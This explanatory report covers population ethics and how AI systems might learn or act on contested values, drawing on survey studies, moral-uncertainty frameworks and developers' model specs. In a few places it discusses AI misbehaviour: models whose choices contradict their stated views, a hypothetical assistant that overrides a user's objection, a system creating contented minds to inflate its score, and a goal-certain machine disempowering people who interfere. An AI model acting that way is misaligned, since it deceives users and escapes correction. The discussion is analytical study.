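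The second experiment held total happiness constant. It asked 427 participants to compare 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 with 6,000 at 40, and to make the same comparison with 4 and 6 million people and with 4 and 6 billion. They clearly preferred the populations with higher average happiness, scoring 2.28 on a scale where 1 was the strongest preference for them. Another 398 participants gave similar answers about suffering. Fewer than half of all participants realised that the totals were equal, but those who calculated them correctly answered in much the same way.

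In the last two experiments, participants chose between a better average and a better total. Some were told to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. In the table, 1 means choosing the better average and 7 the better total.

| Choice | Gut reaction | Careful thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100, or 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 1,000 at 100, or 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
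| 1,000 at 100, or 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 at 100, or a billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 at 100, with or without another 1,000 at 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| 1,000 at −100, with or without another 1,000 at −10 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 at −100, with or without another 1,000 at −90 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

People would give up some average welfare for a larger population. They were roughly indifferent between the smaller and larger populations when welfare in the larger one was 70, but when it was 50, even a billion people did not make up for the lower welfare.

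The preferences in the last two rows are harder to defend. The low scores mean that participants tended to prefer the world with the higher average happiness, which here is the one with an extra thousand people in misery, since they raise the average. But when asked in general terms whether it is good or bad for new unhappy people to come into existence in such cases, participants on average said it is bad (3.31, where 4 is neutral). Of the participants who judged unhappy populations, 35% said it is bad after favouring the extra sufferers in the concrete choices.

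Careful thought moved every score in the table towards the total, but only in the second row did the mean score cross the midpoint. For the unhappy populations, the shift was small enough that it could be due to chance. Caviola and colleagues also warn that the effect may come from how they presented the problems. Their descriptions made the average easy to see, but participants had to multiply to find the total. If the total were easier to see, gut reactions might favour it.

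### Do the answers show what people value?

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess this work in 2025. According to a summary by David Reinstein, one of them, Bruers, rated the study highly but had only weak confidence that people reject the asymmetry. Bruers expects people's answers to depend on which other populations are available, and thinks more people might accept the asymmetry if that let them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

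The second evaluator, who is anonymous, had deeper doubts. The participants had never chosen between populations, and their answers had no consequences for them, so they may have reported what seemed socially proper. Most of the experiments also excluded anyone who rejected the researchers' assumptions, though some may have had good reasons to do so. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) adds that the utilitarian framework leaves out important parts of human flourishing.

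These problems matter most for the absolute figures, such as the 76% or the indifference at 70, which are the ones a value-learning system would need. A bias shared by every participant undermines those figures but, as the evaluator accepts, not a comparison between two groups, such as the one between gut reactions and careful thought.

### Fitting a formula to inconsistent answers

A system that must give every future a number cannot keep all these judgements. It could discard some, as the noisy choice formula from earlier in the report does automatically by giving most influence to the firmest and most frequent answers. But participants' approval of adding a thousand people at −10 to a miserable world is 1.5 to 1.7 points from neutral, while their general disapproval of such additions is only 0.7 points from neutral. A system that kept the stronger judgement would learn that creating miserable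 people can improve a world. To prevent this, the designers could tell it to trust general principles over particular cases, but that would be a normative assumption of their own.

Another option is to average people's moral positions. The second evaluator calls it a fallacy to report that average as what "people believe", since it may be nobody's position. In Allanson and Robson's sample, a majority care about total welfare and a minority care about average welfare. Averaging their positions would suggest that people care about a mixture of the two, but only 15% of the sample do.

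Even perfectly consistent answers would cover only a few cases, and the ranking of the rest depends on the shape of the formula. For example, three formulas fit an indifference between 1,000 people at 100 and 100,000 at 70. The first multiplies average welfare by N to the power of 0.077. The second multiplies the average by a bonus for size, which is zero at 1,000 people and rises towards a ceiling of 43%. The third is the critical-level view with a level of 69.7. The table shows whether each formula ranks a world above or below 1,000 people at 100.

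| World | Survey answers | Power of N | Bonus with a ceiling | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | above | above | above | above |
| 100,000 at 50 | below | below | below | below |
| A million at 50 | below | below | below | below |
| A billion at 50 | below | above | below | below |
| 10³⁰ people at 1 | nobody asked | above | below | below |

The first formula gets one answer wrong and implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The other two fit every survey answer in the table but disagree about other cases. For example, 10,000 people at 60 are better than 1,000 at 60 under the formula with the bonus, but worse under the one with the critical level, because it counts every life below 69.7 as a loss. The survey answers can't show which of the two is right.

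Allanson and Robson extrapolate in this way when they report that 53% of their 79 participants find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant. They inferred this by adding more and more people with a health of 1 out of 100 to each participant's fitted formula, rather than by asking the participants. As N grows, h approaches 1, so W grows without limit if β is above zero and τ is below 1. For anyone with a positive β, the verdict on an unimaginably large population therefore depends on whether twelve choices about groups of one to fifty million people suggest a τ of 0 or 2. Those choices are very weak evidence for such a fine distinction.

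A formula also needs to specify whom it covers. *Population ethical intuitions* didn't say whether anyone lived outside the civilisations it described. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that this matters a great deal on the average view. Suppose a billion other people have lives at zero. Adding ten people at 100 raises the overall average to about one millionth, and adding 2,000 people at 1 raises it to about two millionths. The average view then ranks adding the 2,000 barely good lives higher, much as the total view would. If the other people's average is below zero, the average view can even rank adding enough bad lives above adding good ones.

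Readers have already drawn different conclusions from the same data. Caviola and colleagues suggest that many people, on reflection, may support a broadly total view, which would give enormous weight to future generations. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* emphasises that people grew more sensitive to the size of unhappy populations and less sensitive to the size of happy ones, and concludes that preventing futures with vast numbers of miserable beings should come first.

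### What language models might add

A language model can answer any number of population questions, including those that nobody has put to the public. But researchers do not yet seem to have tested models directly on Parfit's or Arrhenius's comparisons. The nearest evidence is in *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and fitted a value to each outcome. For GPT-4o, these values correctly predicted 92% of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for random answers.

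The largest models' preferences were cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. This doesn't show that they would be consistent about populations, because the paradoxes of population ethics depend on carefully chosen comparisons that a random sample of everyday outcomes would hardly ever contain. The models also had to choose one outcome every time, with no option to mark two outcomes as equally good or impossible to compare.

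Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how many lives in one group a model would trade for a life in another. The models favoured some groups in these trades, although they denied ranking lives when asked directly. So a model's stated view on population ethics might not match the view implied by its choices.

Developers can change these preferences. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91%. Developers could train a model on survey answers about populations in the same way, but the model would also learn the contradictions in those answers.

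### Counting minds that a system creates

Surveys record the judgements of people who already exist. A powerful system might create minds with their own preferences, and its designers would have to decide whether to count those preferences.

Suppose ten billion people each have their preferences satisfied to a level of 60, for a total of 600 billion. The system could build a trillion digital minds whose only preference is that a certain light stays on, and satisfy each of them to a level of 100 by keeping it on. Even if this used so many resources that each human's satisfaction fell to 10, the total would rise to about 100 trillion. The average would also rise, from 60 to about 99, so replacing the total view with the average view doesn't remove the incentive to build these minds.

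Asking everyone affected wouldn't help, because nearly all the votes would come from minds that the system had designed to be content. People's judgements may also depend on their own circumstances. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) points out that people living in a huge population with low welfare might find it repugnant to prefer a policy that led to a small, very happy population. The paper argues that the calculation should include the judges' reactions. The result would then depend on who the judges are, so a system that can create judges could change it.

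The designers could count only people alive when the system starts. The system would then gain nothing by creating contented minds, but it could mistreat any it did create. Children born the following year would count only if existing people cared about them. Counting everyone who would have existed without the system would include those children but still leave the created minds unprotected.

A third rule counts the frustrations of created minds but not their satisfactions. This protects them and removes the incentive to mass-produce them. The rule is a form of the asymmetry, and only about 15% of Spears's respondents held the strict version of the asymmetry for human children. Someone could defend the rule for digital minds alone, but would have to explain why their happiness matters less than human happiness.

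Another possibility is to discount copies. *Replication Ethics* (2017) considers views on which a life very similar to existing ones adds less value, or none. A trillion identical minds might then count for little more than one. But the system could make each mind slightly different, and the paper does not settle how different two lives must be for both to count in full. It also notes that such a discount strengthens the case for the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everyone else's. The discount would apply to humans, because they resemble one another, but not to the monster, which is unique.

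All these rules assume that someone can tell whether a created mind has any welfare. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what language models said they preferred with what they chose in a virtual environment. The two matched well enough in some models that satisfied preferences could, in principle, serve as a measure of welfare. But the researchers found that the answers shifted when they changed the conditions, and they are still unsure whether they measured welfare at all. If the trillion minds have no welfare, the humans gave up most of what they wanted for nothing, but if they have it, a rule that ignores them could permit suffering on a larger scale than any in human history.

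## How a system can act while the questions stay open

A system that could build a trillion digital minds has to choose whether to build them, even if nobody can tell whether they would have any welfare. Ruth's assistant faces a smaller version of this problem every evening, since leaving the video site open is a choice, just as blocking it is. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to act before anyone has answered the moral question.

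### Asking the person

In an assistance game, a person and a machine both score points according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues published a well-known version in 2016, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong found nothing in this design to favour Ruth's words over her actions. Because the machine is unsure of its goal, it can often score higher by watching, asking questions and accepting corrections.

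Suppose Ruth's assistant doesn't know whether her manuscript is due tomorrow. If it is, blocking the videos is worth 10 to her. If it isn't, she needs the rest, and blocking them is worth −6. The annoyance of a question is worth −1. If the two cases are equally likely, blocking without asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average. Asking first is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so the assistant asks. If it is 95% sure the manuscript is due tomorrow, blocking at once is worth 9.2 and asking first only 8.5, so it blocks the videos without asking.

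Asking works here because Ruth knows when the manuscript is due and the assistant knows what her answer will mean. The assistant might also ask whether she wants the site blocked. The assistant's designers have assumed that this question has one true answer and that Ruth's replies are right 80% of the time, so each reply changes the odds by a factor of four. But Ruth says yes in the morning and no in the evening. Asking on three mornings would bring the odds to 64 to 1 in favour of blocking, while asking on three evenings instead would bring them to 64 to 1 against. If the assistant asks equally often at both times, the answers cancel out and the odds end where they started.

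The assistant that asks in the mornings will also handle a protest badly. When Ruth objects at eight in the evening, the odds that she wants the block fall from 64:1 to 16:1, which is still a 94% chance. Although the assistant was built to accept correction, its model of her answers implies that this objection is probably a mistake, so it keeps the site blocked.

The designers could give the assistant several models of which answers count and let it learn which model is right. But if two models predict the same answers, no answer can change their relative probabilities, so the choice between them depends on the designers' starting guess. Asking Ruth which of her answers should count leads back to the regress that Bernheim and Rangel described.

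People may not have a consistent view about futures with different populations, because they can prefer one future to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Eckersley thinks human supervision still helps, but notes that people often miss important principles and don't question the advice of decision-support software enough.

### Weighing moral theories by credence

If nobody knows which population axiology is right, a system could still act on its credence in each one, meaning its degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Greaves and Ord (2017) examine a rule for doing this in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*. The system multiplies an option's value under each theory by its credence in that theory, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest sum. Greaves and Ord call this sum the option's expected moral value.

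A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose someone is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is right and 10% sure of egoism, but divides the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism. Egoism then has the highest credence, at 10% against 9% for each version, so she must follow it even when all ten versions condemn what it recommends.

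Expected moral value avoids this problem, but it needs a common scale. The average view measures welfare per person, while the total view measures the sum of everyone's welfare. Neither theory includes an exchange rate between the two units, so a designer has to choose one.

Suppose population A has 10 people at a welfare level of 100, and population B has 100,000 people at a level of 1. The designer multiplies values on the average view by ten, so that both views assign the same value to any population of ten people, and gives the total view a credence of only 1%.

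| | Average view (times ten) | Total view | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B: 100,000 people at 1 | 10 | 100,000 | 1,009.9 |

The system chooses B, even though it is 99% sure that B is the worse population. On the average view, A is better by 990, which counts for 0.99 × 990 = 980.1. On the total view, B is better by 99,000, which counts for 0.01 × 99,000 = 990.

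A different scale only changes how many people at 1 it takes to beat A. If the scale makes the two views match for populations of a hundred instead of ten, A beats B, but a million people at 1 still beat A. On the average view, A's advantage over people at 1 can't exceed a fixed amount, while on the total view the larger population's advantage grows without limit as people are added.

Greaves and Ord show that the same thing happens with a wide range of rival theories. They say that in large enough populations, the total view "overpowers" the others at any credence above zero. This can reverse the common intuition that it's better to add a person with a mediocre life to a nearly empty world than to a full one. Suppose the system keeps the scale and credences in the table, and considers adding one person at 1 to a world where everyone is at 100. If ten people live there, the fall in the average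 counts for 89.1 and the new life for only 0.01, so the system shouldn't add her. If a million people live there, the fall in the average counts for less than 0.001 and the new life still counts for 0.01, so it should.

Overpowering could affect real decisions. In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. People alive now could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. On the total view, the sacrifice gives up welfare equivalent to 7 million lives and saves the equivalent of 700 million. The net gain is 99 times the loss that a person-affecting view counts, so about 1% credence in the total view is enough to justify the sacrifice. This comparison assumes that the two views agree about the value of helping someone who already exists. For a plan to settle other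 planets, a credence of about one in a hundred million would be enough.

The theory that dominates in large populations is often a critical-level view. Critical-level views combine into a single view whose level is their weighted average, and the total view counts as one with a level of zero. If the system gives 1% weight to the total view, 1% to a critical level of 25 and the rest to the average view, it will behave in large populations as though the critical level were 12.5. It will not prefer any number of people at welfare 1 to A, but it will prefer 100,000 people at 13. That is better than the original result, but perhaps not by enough to satisfy someone who found the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable.

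### When small credences should count

One response is to reject expected moral value because it leads here. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with this, and compare the problem to a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any benefit you name. If there is any chance that he is telling the truth, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value once the benefit is large enough. Most people would keep the wallet, but they still insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. So the puzzle gives us a reason to change how we treat absurdly small probabilities, but little reason to ignore small probabilities in general.

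They think reducing extinction risk is more like buying insurance than like Pascal's mugging. The total view has serious defenders, so an honest inquirer should probably give it at least 1% credence, and few people find its advice about extinction repugnant. They think choosing a vast, drab population is closer to the mugging, because an arbitrarily small credence in the total view can lead to that choice if the population is large enough.

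This distinction doesn't resolve the example in the table. The credence there is 1%, about the lowest figure they consider reasonable, and B has only 100,000 people. A designer who wanted the system to choose A couldn't ensure that just by making it ignore tiny credences.

Another response is to rescale the theories for each decision, so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same size on every theory. With only A and B available, each theory's gap counts as 1, and A wins by 0.99 to 0.01 however many people B contains. But the ranking now depends on which other options are available. If the credence in the total view rises to 10%, A still wins, by 0.9 to 0.1. Now suppose a third option is added, a single person at −1,000, which both theories rank last. The difference between A and B becomes only 9% of the range on the average view, but it is still 98% on the total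 view, so B wins by 0.098 to 0.081.

### Moral parliaments and bargains

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person unsure about morality could imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. In Newberry and Ord's development of the idea, the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. This gives a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so nobody has to act on an unlucky draw.

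In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. Her credence is 40% in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on eating pork. Pork pie is best according to her favourite theory, and linguine with clams is acceptable to theories that total 50% of her credence. But the parliament would probably choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

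With A and B as the only options, 99 delegates vote for A and one for B, and A wins at any population size. If a third option is added, with 1,000 people at 99.5, all the delegates vote for it. The average-view delegates prefer it because they would expect an average of 99.01 from a lottery between A and B, and the total-view delegate prefers it by a wide margin. Maximising expected moral value would also select it. But if B had a million people instead of 100,000, maximising expected moral value would select B, while the delegates would still all vote for the compromise. Newberry and Ord count this kind of result in the parliament's favour, because maximising expected value tends to select extreme options rather than compromises.

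Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament's choices can be inconsistent. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A system that put these choices to the parliament one at a time could keep switching from one option to the next. Deciding everything in a single session would prevent this, but the session would be too large for anyone to work out the result.

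Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined negotiations with a formula that economists use for bargaining, named after John Nash. The system chooses the option that maximises

$$\prod_i (u_i-d_i)^{p_i}$$

where uᵢ is the value of the option on theory i, dᵢ is the value on that theory if the bargaining fails, and pᵢ is the credence in the theory. Multiplying a theory's values by a million doesn't change which option wins, so the designer needs no exchange rate. If failure means the worst available result for each theory, the solution for A and B is a lottery with a 99% chance of A and a 1% chance of B, however large B is.

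But the theories aren't really bargaining, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and someone has to choose the d values. Some choices let a theory with very little credence determine the outcome. The result also depends on whether the system considers decisions separately or together. And the method ranks dividing a charity budget 60–40 equally with tossing a weighted coin to decide where all of it goes, although most people who like the division would dislike the coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of the expected-value approach is better.

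Money can often be divided between moral theories. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, giving each charity a share that matches their credence in the theories recommending it. But the future can't be divided into 99% a small, happy population and 1% a vast, drab one unless the two can exist side by side.

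### Leaving the ranking incomplete

All these methods try to reach a definite choice, but Eckersley thinks a system making high-stakes decisions should sometimes have no definite ranking to act on. He starts from the impossibility theorems, which show that no complete ranking of populations respects all our firm judgements. Trading total welfare against average welfare at a fixed rate doesn't help, because a rate that seems sensible for today's population would make the average irrelevant in a much larger one. Building in one of the unwelcome conclusions would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which to accept. The remaining option is to make the system's objective uncertain.

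He describes two ways to do this. One is a partial ordering, in which some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. This lets the system record that a supervisor is torn between two outcomes. Current systems usually assume instead that she has no information or considers them about equally good.

The other way is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that one future is better. Eckersley proves a limit on how confident such a system can be. Any complete ranking must contradict at least one judgement in a circle. If the system spreads its belief over complete rankings, the chances of contradicting each judgement must add up to at least 1, so in a circle of n judgements, at least one has a 1/n chance or more of being wrong. That chance is at least a third for the three conflicting judgements in the mere addition argument, and at least a sixth for the six-step circle from Arrhenius's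 theorem.

Incomplete rankings still give plenty of guidance. If everyone in one future is better off than everyone in another of the same size, the system can choose the first. When two options have no ranking, Eckersley suggests that the system could do nothing, ask a supervisor, choose at random, treat them as equal, look for a clearly better option or do more research. He accepts that none of these is ideal.

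In the childcare subsidy case, for example, doing nothing also selects one population over another, and a supervisor may hold conflicting judgements herself. It is worth looking for a version of the subsidy that does well on every plausible view, but there may not be one.

Choosing at random can leave the system with a result that is worse by its own standards. Suppose it ranks one plan above another only if the plan does better at every critical level from 0 to 25. It starts with a plan for 10 people at a welfare level of 100, worth 1,000 at a critical level of 0 and 750 at a critical level of 25. A plan for 50 people at 30 is worth 1,500 and 250, so the system can't rank the two, and it randomly chooses to switch. Then someone offers a plan for 10 people at 99, worth 990 and 740. The system can't rank this against the plan for 50 people either, so it might switch again. It would then have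 swapped 10 people at 100 for 10 people at 99. It could avoid this by remembering every plan it has turned down and refusing anything definitely worse, but its choice would then depend on its history, not only on the current options.

If the system assigns probabilities to moral theories, it can use a more definite rule. Eckersley suggests taking the action most likely to be best if it leads the next one by a set margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. With 99% credence in the average view, the system would choose A over B at any population size. This rule avoids overpowering because it ignores how much better an option is under each theory, but sometimes the size of the difference matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with 51% credence in a theory that slightly favours an option and 49% in one according to which it is enormously worse. With a margin of ten percentage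 points, the system would ask for supervision in that case, but if the credences were 60% and 40%, it would take the option without asking.

Eckersley also conjectures that uncertainty would make powerful systems safer. A machine that is certain of an open-ended goal has a reason to disempower anyone who might interfere, while an uncertain one would leave others alone unless they threatened a wide range of goals. The conjecture seems to depend on how the machine handles its uncertainty. If it uses expected moral value, it combines its possible goals into a single complete ranking, which it could pursue as ruthlessly as a goal it was certain of.

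### Giving the system a narrower job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, instead of trying to satisfy the preferences of a person or of humanity. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A tool with a narrow task would follow the norms of that task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. There would then be many systems with different jobs and rules, rather than one powerful system that acts on everyone's combined preferences.

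A system's role can settle how it should act even when Ruth's preferences don't. If she hires a writing coach, she expects the coach to ask why she skipped writing last night, but she would be annoyed if a librarian asked. Software in either role could behave properly without knowing whether writing is really worth 4 or −1 to her. Similarly, a program that advises a minister on childcare could set out what each population view implies and let the minister decide.

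Under the proposal, developers would also ask people easier questions. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers now often pool people's overall preferences and treat the result as a judgement about what is acceptable. Someone may prefer an assistant that flatters her and still agree that assistants shouldn't flatter people. If developers ask for her view of the norm, they can use her answer without reconciling it with everything else she wants.

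But a role settles only what people have agreed it involves. The general assistant is the hardest case, because Ruth uses the same software as a coach, a librarian and company on a dull evening. The dispute at eight o'clock is partly about which of these roles it should take. Negotiation also requires people who can take part. Future generations can't, so people alive now would have to represent them, and how much weight to give future people is one of the questions in dispute.

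The agreement must also last when people dislike its results. Someone might accept a fair procedure in general and then reject the rule it produces about her own phone. To find out whether people would defer, researchers would have to ask them again after a decision went against them, because a survey taken beforehand measures support among people who haven't yet lost anything.

### The rules developers have published

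The companies that make chat assistants have already written job descriptions for them, though without anything like a negotiation among everyone affected. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values it wants them to have, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues published in January 2026. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company's models should behave.

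OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The revised spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness is the foundation, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

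Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a user is asking for, the deeper goal behind it, and the standards she would take for granted. Claude should also respect her right to make decisions about her own life and care about her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should still try to fix it her way.

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant at breakfast to block the video site that evening, then at eight asks it to unblock the site. Both sets of rules seem to imply much the same response. The assistant would block the site as she first asked. At eight it would remind her of her plan because of her long-term interests, and perhaps ask whether she had changed her mind. It would then follow her latest instruction and unblock the site if she still wanted it to.

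This is a reasonable default for a company with a huge number of users whose lives it can't see. It also favours the evening wish, because a person who gives in to temptation always gives her latest instruction while she is tempted. If Ruth says at breakfast, "Don't unblock it tonight, whatever I tell you," her right to run her own life supports both keeping the block and removing it. An assistant that keeps the block has decided that people may bind their later selves, at least for an evening.

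Anthropic and OpenAI both give people's stated preferences more weight than the preferences their habits reveal. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good, rather than out of compulsion, as they might with an app built for engagement. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it tells her that it is assuming them and lets her correct it. It shouldn't slant an answer towards a view it thinks she would like to hear, though she can openly ask it to present a particular view. On style, however, OpenAI treats users' feedback and context as evidence of what they prefer, so behaviour has more influence there.

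Anthropic uses a different standard for dependence, closer to an idealised preference. People may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can supply it. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. By this test, an assistant that knows Ruth wants to become a better novelist should hesitate before writing her next chapter, even if she asks for it. But the assistant has to predict what she would endorse, and Anthropic warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. When a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask.

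Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tries to settle contested moral questions by choosing a theory. Infobae reports that OpenAI's models are supposed to answer objectively by default. Anthropic describes good values as care and practical wisdom rather than a fixed list of correct answers. It also tells Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its broader ethical principles, because training may have given Claude mistaken values that people will need to correct. This is a sensible precaution when nobody can check a model's values directly, although the people correcting it may have inconsistent values too.

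Both companies say that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. The documents may also be least helpful in the hardest cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict.

For a chat assistant, declining to take sides is often enough. It can explain to a minister what the total and average views imply about a childcare subsidy and let the minister decide. A program that allocates a hospital's scanner overnight can't refer every choice between a longer life for one patient and a better chance of having children for another to a person, so whoever sets its priorities has to make that choice before the patients arrive.
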